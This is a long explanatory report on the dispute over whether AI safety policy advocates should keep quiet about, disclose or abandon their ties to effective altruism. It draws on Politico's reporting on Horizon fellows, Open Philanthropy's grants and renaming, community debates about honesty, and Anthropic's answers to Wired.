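# Whether AI safety policy advocates should downplay their ties to effective altruism

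## How ties to effective altruism became a problem in AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Reducing catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is one of its main causes. Many people who press governments to regulate advanced AI came to the subject through EA, and its donors still fund many of them. Since the end of 2022, those ties have been a liability. The advocates disagree about whether to keep quiet about their ties, state them openly or give up the EA name.

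The movement began at Oxford University. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more than the present* (2022) traces its ideas to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, to Nick Bostrom's work at Oxford on threats to humanity, and to early research in Berkeley, California, on the long-term effects of AI. Its first adherents looked for the charities that saved the most lives per dollar and favoured mosquito nets against malaria. Part of the movement then took up longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. Extinction would cancel every future life, so even a small cut in its probability can look like a bargain: if a trillion people might otherwise live, lowering the risk by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. On this reasoning advanced AI, which many effective altruists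 thought could end civilisation, moved towards the top of the list. (Nobody has to be a longtermist to fear that outcome, since it would also kill people alive today.)

Much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On its *Technology Policy Fellowship* page, Open Philanthropy argued for spending in Washington on the grounds that AI and biotechnology can profoundly shape society and that US government policy will shape both technologies.

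The movement's best-known donor, however, was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted him of a fraud that cost customers as much as $10 billion. His crimes had nothing to do with AI policy, but they changed how people first heard of effective altruism. When the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon explained the movement to readers in October 2023, he called it one "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", without mentioning its donations for mosquito nets.

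### Politico's article of October 2023

Bordelon gave that explanation in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023. His main subject was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains technology specialists, helps them find positions in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, and pays their salaries there for a year or two. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to do this. Bordelon counted more than a dozen AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, and wrote that the grantmaker had "effectively created" Horizon in 2022.

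Some of the fellows worked for senators involved in writing AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators on whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied for AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at two think tanks, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

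The offices played down the fellows' role. A spokesperson for Young said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised theirs. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Horizon was a small item beside the rest of Open Philanthropy's spending. These are the main grants that Bordelon listed:

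| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | AI safety work |
| CSET | 2019 | $55 million | Launch of the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
| First class of fellows | 2022 | Nearly $3 million | Fellowships in AI and biosecurity policy |
| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | Support for a group that later organised a public letter on extinction risk |
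| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity research |

The same donors had ties to the companies that any AI law would govern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND and had been CSET's founding director, had just joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

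Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But he had found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that invited applications from people who shared the grantmaker's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. The same document praised "ideological diversity" and did not ask for a particular worldview. By October 2023, the language no longer appeared on Horizon's web page about the fellowship.

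*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the first call for applicants, was blunter. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, for placements starting in 2022. Apart from seniority, the first quality the organisers wanted was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". The denials of 2023 were in the present tense and may well have been accurate about Horizon at the time. A person can also share an interest in catastrophic risk and think the risk is low. But the organisers did ask for something close to a shared outlook in the first class, and they did so publicly, on a site that few congressional staff would have had reason to read.

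### The charges and the answers

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI firms. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". For comparison, he imagined the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a nominally separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

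Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain. Disclosing the funding would not resolve this objection. Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's likely tasks. In his view, the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, which he called "a conflict of interest".

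Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, answered that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices, and that their views on existential risk varied widely. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the grantmaker had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it was paying them directly. He called the idea that its people acted for financial gain "misguided". Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, Levine said, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his stake back into philanthropy. Both spokesmen pointed to other groups that fund congressional technology fellows, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In an interview the following month, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers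 Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot added that Horizon turns away donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

The record is mixed on whether the ties were masked. Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first class of fellows, their host organisations and the exact sum it spent on them, $2,869,940, so anyone who looked could find the connection. But Levine would not say how much the grantmaker had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from it. Horizon's claim to independence rested partly on that share. Neither man gave a reason in his reply for withholding the information.

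Stretton's charge is harder to assess. The comparison with other fellowships shows that Horizon was doing something ordinary, but it does not rebut his charge, because his rule would apply to any fellowship whose funder wants something from Congress. Open Philanthropy seems to have acted mostly out of conviction. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon himself said that even critics thought most of these people were "true believers".

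The theory that they were serving the AI companies also has a weakness. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing that June, saying it "looks like picking winners". Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest firms. Congress never passed the licensing plan, so neither prediction was tested.

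The episode in the October article that came closest to secrecy involved RAND. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon described as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND's spokesman explained that the draft was not final.

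### From money to culture

In mid-December 2023, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had shaped parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, and that some of their colleagues had objected to the think tank's links with effective altruism. He told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy's money had a "chilling effect" in Washington, where people who thought existential risk was getting too much attention were reluctant to say so on the record.

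His article of 30 December, which circulates as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, focused more on the people than on the grants. He compared the effective altruists arriving in Washington to religious converts, and described a group house in the north-west of the city, a taste for polyamory, and a mostly young, white and well-off membership. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult and said its members could be recognised because they went by three initials, "like SBF". Roel Dobbe, who studies systems safety at Delft University of Technology, had stopped describing his work as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now".

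The movement also had defenders. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, credited it with working on AI "when it wasn't on anyone's radar". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, pointed out that people had derided its work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived. Representative Ted Lieu thought the advocates were sincere, but wondered why so few of them ever asked him to regulate facial recognition.

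Much of the December article is gossip, and its harshest sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing EA-linked funding. It may still matter more than the October article to the dispute over the label, because an organisation can answer questions about its money by publishing its accounts, but that does little to help a fellow whose new colleagues have come to associate EA with a cult.

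The accusation grew stronger as other writers repeated the story. Four days after the October article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, a word Bordelon had not used. In February 2024, Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that two non-profits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists and had each spent close to $100,000 in three months. The next month, the New York Post said the effective altruism movement was "secretly" placing followers in Biden's White House.

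Senator Ted Cruz cited both the Post and Bordelon in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in July. It was one of four letters in which he asked federal agencies about staff whose salaries were paid from outside. In September, the same committee office described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies" in a letter to RAND. The description was wrong, because Open Philanthropy was the foundation of a couple who had invested in one of the companies and made a grant to the other.

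Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Department of Defense, disputed the claim that effective altruists had taken over AI policy in Washington. He told VentureBeat in early 2024 that officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong.

### Britain and the European Union

Politico had already published a British version of the story, Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Bordelon repeated its thesis a month later, writing that researchers with ties to effective altruism "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

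Campaigners used Clarke's article. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) cites it in a list of connections around the summit, though some of those ties are plainly commercial. For example, one Sunak appointee was on leave from an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the article for the complaint that talk of existential risk drew attention away from enforcing existing law. If effective altruists did dominate British policy, they got less from it than dominance would suggest, since Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks but held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

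There is little comparable reporting on the European Union. Around the time Elon Musk took over Twitter, Politico wrote about the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit partly funded by Musk that lobbied on the EU's AI Act from a three-person Brussels office. According to a summary by NEWS.am, the article presented the institute's ties to effective altruism as a handicap. But Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament working on the Act, called the institute's staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise.

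The other notable piece is a much more recent comment article for the regulatory news service MLex, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* In it, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's priorities have growing influence there. Those officials will help enforce an existing law, so if he is right, their links matter more than those of the people who brief a senator.

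### The Washington Examiner returns to Horizon

In 2023, most of the named critics came from the side of the AI debate that cares about bias, privacy and civil rights. By 2025, the pressure was coming from the right, over a different policy. On 6 November 2025, the Washington Examiner published Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His concern was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support as a check on China.

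Schmad found that Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Horizon wrote in its profiles that one fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls" and that another had researched them at the Commerce Department's export bureau. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of top chips priority over foreign ones.

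Schmad did not show that the fellow had any role in the bill, and Banks's office did not reply to his questions. A source close to Horizon told him that the fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical of effective altruism. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. The party split somewhat supports this, since an organisation trying to serve one side would be unlikely to have placed its fellows this way.

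The funding figures are less favorable to Horizon. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but the couple's money was clearly a very large part of its funding in the year when Zwetsloot declined to give Bordelon the share.

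The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), about Matheny's hiring of a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the Biden White House. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The article acknowledges that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's opinions. It reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By late 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name.

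### Silence, concealment, disclosure and abandonment

Skaggs asked for full disclosure of where the fellows were "coming from", which could mean who paid them or what their philosophy was. Much of the later argument is ambiguous in the same way, so this report uses "EA affiliation" to mean any real tie to the movement, whether through funding, a past job, membership of its community or the influence of its ideas. People can have an EA affiliation without calling themselves effective altruists, and some who are close to the movement but decline the label describe themselves as "EA-adjacent".

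*Silence* means not raising the affiliation but answering truthfully if asked. For example, a fellow introduces herself to a committee's staff only as a biosecurity specialist, but when the staff director asks who pays her, she says Horizon and explains where its money comes from. *Concealment* means hiding, denying or minimising the affiliation, especially in reply to a question. It would be concealment if the same fellow had run her university's effective altruism group but told the staff director that she had vaguely heard of the movement. Alstott's email to the Omidyar Network was not concealment in this sense, because he was withholding who wrote a draft, not a tie to effective altruism.

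*Disclosure* means stating the affiliation openly, but people often confuse disclosing funding with disclosing belief. Open Philanthropy disclosed funding when it published the fellows' names and hosts. Moskovitz disclosed a belief when he publicly identified with effective altruism. A researcher at CSET may be funded by Open Philanthropy and think existential risk is overblown, while a convinced effective altruist on an ordinary government salary has no grant to disclose. Skaggs's comparison with AIPAC concerns money, which people in Washington are already used to disclosing. The December article was largely about belief, and congressional staff do not usually have to disclose their moral views.

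*Abandonment* means giving up the label. Some people give up the views too, like the philosopher Émile Torres, who left the movement and became one of its fiercest critics. A think tank that deletes "effective altruism" from its website but keeps the same funder, staff and agenda has given up only the label.

Outsiders can lack the facts they need to tell whether an organization is concealing something. Bordelon established that Horizon had removed its recruitment wording of August 2022, but not whether it was still looking for applicants who shared its funder's interest in catastrophic risk. If it was, the removal was concealment, but if it had stopped, it was removing a description that was no longer true.

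## The case for keeping quiet about the label or dropping it

People who keep quiet about their ties to effective altruism have little reason to publish essays explaining why. The fullest case for silence comes from discussions among effective altruists, especially one in 2024 that began when an organiser urged them to acknowledge the affiliation publicly. Some who disagreed feared for their careers, while others had reasons that would apply even if the movement were popular.

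### The cost to a career

A policy worker who started out as a civil servant has described years of mentioning EA only in trusted settings and avoiding any permanent record of a connection, because EA had a mixed reputation in government. This kept options open, including a run for office, where the name might make people think of longtermism, elitism and the FTX scandal.

Other people have experienced what the policy worker feared. An organiser for the movement in Switzerland found that people, particularly in the policy world, declined to speak at events or even share them because of the name. The organiser also once missed out on a job, partly because of the affiliation. In Washington, the hostility comes from both parties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats a former Biden official's remark that "in DC, on the left they think EAs are the devil". By September 2026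 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

The policy worker has nevertheless become more open about their EA ties. Most people they meet either don't know what EA is or react neutrally or well to an explanation, and a job with fairly visible EA links had made hiding the connection feel harder to justify. This is encouraging but weak evidence because, as one participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out, nobody can count the opportunities they were never offered.

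A risk to one's career is a good reason to leave EA off a CV or out of an introduction. One effective altruist who talks freely about the movement in person removed their surname from an online account, reasoning that this was worthwhile even if there was only a 5% chance of needing a job elsewhere after the movement's reputation had worsened. Career risk is a much weaker reason to dodge a question about EA. An employer who asks about the tie has shown that it matters to the hiring decision, and a false answer prevents the employer from making an informed one.

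### What listeners take the label to mean

A development economist gave a different reason for avoiding the label. Other development economists would correctly take "I am an EA" to mean that the speaker cares a lot about cost-effectiveness. A stranger in the San Francisco Bay Area would take it to mean that the speaker thinks AI risk is a big deal, a view this economist doesn't hold. The economist doesn't try to hide the connection but finds the label unhelpful in most conversations.

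For somebody who works on AI policy, the example supports the opposite conclusion, because the stranger's guess would usually be right and is probably what a congressional office would most want to know. Other guesses would still mislead. One commenter expected readers of opinion columns to assume that any effective altruist was a Luddite or agreed with everything FTX did.

Another commenter had organised for a local chapter, attended the movement's conferences and read its major books, but still could not say what the label commits a person to. Some effective altruists insisted that it required accepting something like utilitarianism, and others insisted that it did not. The commenter also thought the label sounded arrogant, as if people who used it considered themselves more effective and more altruistic than everyone else. Still, the commenter was happy to acknowledge how much EA organisations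 had influenced their work and values.

These are objections to saying "I am an effective altruist", not to stating plain facts such as "I ran the EA group at my university" or "my salary comes from a foundation that also funds EA groups", which are unlikely to mislead anyone. So the argument mostly supports choosing more exact words. It does not justify an evasive answer, which would also leave the listener with a false belief.

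### Ideas without a brand

One participant, who had changed position on the question a few times, thought EA will have succeeded once it is no longer a movement and people simply accept that it is good to do good and to try to do it effectively. A group name gets in the way because it gives opponents a single target and prompts listeners to decide whether the speaker is on their side before considering the idea. Someone who would welcome a point about cost-effectiveness from a neutral source may reject it from a group that seems to be judging them. This participant would readily say "I have been influenced by effective altruism" but would not present as a member, and also does not use the labels "feminist" or "consequentialist" despite owing a lot to both sets of ideas.

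Another commenter applied this idea to politics, saying that politicians should give the movement no credit if that is the best way to put its good ideas into practice.

Legislators should judge a policy on its merits. Whether a licensing rule would entrench the biggest AI companies depends on the rule and the market, and knowing who its author associates with does not help answer that question. Attacks on the author can also draw attention away from the policy. According to Forlini, critics of the administration's campaign against EA call it a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

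One problem with keeping quiet is that legislators often have to take advice on trust. A Senate staffer can check whether a bill defines its terms properly, but not whether AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction. For that she has to rely on the judgement of whoever is briefing her, so it is useful to know where that person's views came from and who pays for the work. Transformer describes a survey of AI safety experts in which Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, acknowledged that for an outside observer "it's difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations".

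Silence also protects people less than it used to, because outsiders now apply the label themselves. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, applies the term "EA formation" to the rationalist community, a network that overlaps with EA and grew out of blogs, whatever its members call themselves. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said that Americans "deserve to know about it". An advocate who never raises the subject may get through a first meeting more easily, but the people she met may then learn of the tie from someone like Sankar.

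### Whether anyone defends concealment

Nobody in these discussions defends lying about the affiliation, and no prominent AI policy advocate appears to have defended it in public. We can infer little from this about what people do in practice, because anyone who believed in concealment would have a reason not to say so. The commenter who wanted politicians to use EA's ideas without crediting it added that they should not be outright deceitful about their links. The policy worker admitted to having at times "distanced myself deliberately", which may have amounted to concealment, but described this as part of a habit they were now revising.

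The most permissive rule came from a commenter who sorted people into allies, competitors and others. The commenter felt obliged to be transparent with allies and truthful with both allies and others, but mentioned no such duty towards competitors. This omission was the closest the discussion came to permitting concealment, although the commenter also claimed to be willing to tell anyone about liking EA. The rule's effect depends on who counts as a competitor, and the commenter was struck that other effective altruists seemed to see their government employers as competitors. A congressional office that has taken on a fellow as a colleague and relies on her advice is surely an ally, so under this rule she ought to raise the affiliation herself.

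Even people who support keeping quiet about EA object to disparaging it. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay defending the movement, accepts that labels carry baggage and that people working on AI safety don't have to foreground what inspired them. But some people have also disparaged EA, which the essay calls a mistake even on tactical grounds, because smart listeners will associate EA with particular views about AI safety anyway. An advocate who disparages the movement therefore discredits those views too.

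### A separate field for AI safety

Dropping the label needs its own defence, since a person can keep quiet about it for years without giving it up. One defence has little to do with reputation. Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, suggested that the two should grow apart, though he stressed that he was very uncertain. He thought the movement and AI safety had been closely bound together until about 2022, but that AI safety was now growing beyond it. He wanted AI safety to expand within the AI and machine learning communities, and EA to expand in other causes and as a movement about its own principles.

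His model was global health and animal welfare. Effective altruists work on both, but both fields are older than the movement, and people can work in them without joining it. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had also proposed a separate movement for AI safety, partly because it would give effective altruism more room.

One reader of *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* compared EA to a university, where people learn what they need and then leave to do the work. Another thought AI safety had already lost recruits because of its overlap with EA, and had met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who did not know AI safety would be discussed there until somebody suggested going. *Why EA community building* argues that separate AI safety groups can attract people who would never come to a discussion of how to do the most good.

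Some people in the movement don't want the separation. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) noted that some people now saw EA as a legacy movement set to fade away. He argued that it should instead take on more of the problems that advanced AI will bring, such as the welfare of AI systems. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, but in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, its web programme director still wants to teach EA's ideas and explicitly encourage people to join the community.

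AI safety depends on EA money far more than global health does. One of Barnes's readers estimated that EA spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone. That is well under 1%, so someone can easily spend a whole career in global health without receiving EA money. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, helped start the AI safety field and has paid for much of it since. If the field declared independence from EA while still relying on that money, the people it pays would be as tied to EA as before. Barnes's proposal makes most sense for newcomers who arrive through computer science or government and have no ties to EA.

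### Too close to the companies

Williams (2026) makes a harsher argument for moving on in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He thinks effective altruists are now too friendly with the AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. The article appeared on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's stock market debut raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

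Ties between the movement's institutions and Anthropic are easy to find. Moskovitz invested in the company early, and staff have moved there from his grantmaker. Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's work on how much was at stake in advanced AI, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He was open about the move, but that does not remove the concern. In the survey that Ngo answered, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

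Still, a financial tie does not determine how an organisation will behave. The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, led a public statement highlighting the risks Anthropic was taking, released the day before the company's share sale. Sankar accuses the same movement of trying to restrict Americans' access to AI, so its critics disagree about whether it is too hard or too soft on the industry.

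If Williams is right, dropping the name alone would make things worse. An advocate who kept the funding and the friends at Anthropic but no longer mentioned EA would have the same conflict of interest, and outsiders would find it harder to see. The argument supports actually cutting ties with EA, which could mean turning down grants or leaving a job. For people unwilling to go that far, it is a reason to disclose their ties.

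### Open Philanthropy's new name

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it gave reasons other than escaping two years of bad press, though that motive was easy to suspect. In its launch essay, Coefficient Giving (2025) called its growing work with other donors "a key reason" for the change. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by the time of the essay.

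Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, and that people often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. Some journalists assumed it was part of OpenAI. The word "Open" also fitted less well than it had in 2014, when it referred partly to unusual transparency, including published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. The organisation found this transparency hard to keep up as it grew.

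These reasons are enough to explain the change, and there is no good evidence that the organisation's real motive was to distance itself from effective altruism. At most, it kept quiet about the movement to a general audience, since neither announcement mentions it. In a public message to effective altruists on the same day, it said that its relationship with the movement had not changed and that it would go on funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

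The new name did not change anyone's affiliation either. The mission and the method of choosing causes stayed the same, and the partnership with Good Ventures was due to grow. The new website matters more to someone trying to trace influence. Each fund now shows its own featured grants in place of one central database, and lists only the contributing donors who agree to appear. That may make it harder to find out who paid for what, the kind of information that the fellowships' critics in Washington wanted disclosed.

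A new name can change who turns up. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes, in a partly fictionalised example, a local EA group that took a neutral name and kept nearly the same causes. At a retreat, only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, where the writer would once have expected about 70%. A talk on earning money to give away left most of the audience unmoved and mildly offended a few.

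The essay's larger worry is that people become what they pretend to be. One reader described how this could happen to an organisation. It hires people for their connections outside EA, the culture shifts slightly, and the staff who care most about existential risk notice and leave. After a few rounds of this, the organisation has the influence it wanted but little interest in using it to reduce existential risk.

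## The case for stating the affiliation openly

People who favour disclosure make three arguments. The first is that concealment deceives listeners who are entitled to know who is advising them. The second is that concealment tends to fail, because the ties are easy to find and an evasive answer then looks worse than the tie itself. The third is that it harms other people connected with effective altruism, because a movement whose successful members keep quiet about their ties becomes known mainly for its scandals. The first two are mainly reasons not to dodge a question about the ties, while the third is a reason to raise the subject unprompted.

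### What a listener is entitled to know

David Skaggs called for full disclosure of where congressional fellows were coming from. Disclosure lets an aide who is briefed by someone with EA ties decide whether to look for a second opinion or ask about the funding. An adviser who hides those ties takes that decision away from the aide.

A person can deceive without saying anything false. Some effective altruists call the habit of only avoiding false statements "shallow honesty" and point out that it earns only shallow trust, since the listener still has to work out what the speaker left out and why. People outside the movement do this too. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that in public he had stressed innovation and the spread of the technology because those arguments made sense to people at the time. His actual motive was a long-term concern about power.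 He believed the arguments he published, but rebutting them would not have addressed his real reason.

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who worked together at the AI safety company Conjecture, attacked this kind of tactical speech in their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that too many of the people they had talked to in AI safety, business and politics believed that stopping progress towards artificial general intelligence would be good but was infeasible, and that anyone who asked for it would be taken less seriously on smaller measures. These people asked only for the smaller measures and avoided outright lies, but Leahy and Alfour thought they were still lying.

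One participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who hide their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, and had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington. Other readers objected that lies of omission are not lies. According to the follow-up post, *on lies and liars*, one of them argued that witnesses would not have to swear to tell "the whole truth" if leaving things out already counted as lying. That may be right about the word "lying", but courts ask for the whole truth because a partial account can mislead a jury as much as a falsehood can.

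The essay is more about hidden beliefs about risk than hidden affiliations. If an advocate privately wants a halt but asks a legislator only for transparency rules, she misleads him about how far her requests will eventually go. An advocate who only leaves out that she ran a university EA group doesn't mislead him about the policy, and she misleads him about herself only if he would have wanted to know.

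Money is easier to disclose than belief because there is usually a plain fact to state. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions Coefficient Giving and needs only a short note in brackets to say that the grantmaker is Transformer's primary funder. Similar notes cover two other donors to Transformer's publisher, and one of these notes was added after publication.

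Disclosing ties will matter more as money from AI companies reaches the groups that scrutinise them. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The publication Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, nearly ten times the total Coefficient Giving had given away, and Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Three other non-profits, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on donations from the companies' employees.

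### Anthropic's answers to Wired

The best-known dispute over concealment concerns a company, Anthropic. In 2025, Wired asked two people there about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the president, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not "identify with that terminology" and had the impression it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the constitution for Claude, said she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

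A pseudonymous post that March, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, compared these answers with a list of ties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. He had also written a guest post for GiveWell, an EA charity evaluator. While advising Open Philanthropy, he had shared a house with GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, who was Daniela's husband and now worked at Anthropic too. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge and had once been married to William MacAskill.

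The list also included financial and oversight ties. Like Moskovitz, the major EA donors Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn had invested in the company early. Its oversight trust had three members at the time. One ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, another was a former managing director of GiveWell, and the third ran a charity that GiveWell had long funded.

The writer concluded that the Amodeis were free not to identify with effective altruism, but that it was dishonest to suggest Anthropic had no strong ties to it. The writer thought they could simply have said that many people at the company are motivated by EA principles.

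Some items on the list are weak. As one defender pointed out, the pledges were more than ten years old, plenty of people outside the movement give to charity, and running a charity that GiveWell funds does not make someone an effective altruist. But later reporting supports the general picture. Transformer found that another co-founder, Ben Mann, had published a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Thirty people are a small share of Anthropic's staff, so Askell's remark may fairly describe the ordinary workplace, but it fits the founders, early investors and trustees much less well.

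An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the two quoted answers were misleading "when taken in isolation" and would not have given them. But the employee sympathised with anyone facing a journalist who is searching their past statements for hypocrisy. Another reader noted that Wired had described the company's EA connections in the same passage, so in that reader's view the answers only corrected the impression that Anthropic was an EA company. Critics replied that Wired's reporter had supplied those facts and that Anthropic deserved no credit for them.

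Declining a label is not lying, and Daniela Amodei is the best judge of what she identifies with. Her other two statements are harder to defend. Her husband had co-founded two of the movement's main institutions, and critics found the couple's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Some readers thought it unfair to quote a wedding website, and one pointed out that marrying an expert does not make someone an expert. "Not the expert" may be literally true, but it suggests that she knows little about the subject.

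The founders may also disagree with today's effective altruism movement. Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists who think nobody should be building such powerful systems. That disagreement would be a good reason to keep a distance from the movement, and either woman could have cited it to Wired without playing down past ties.

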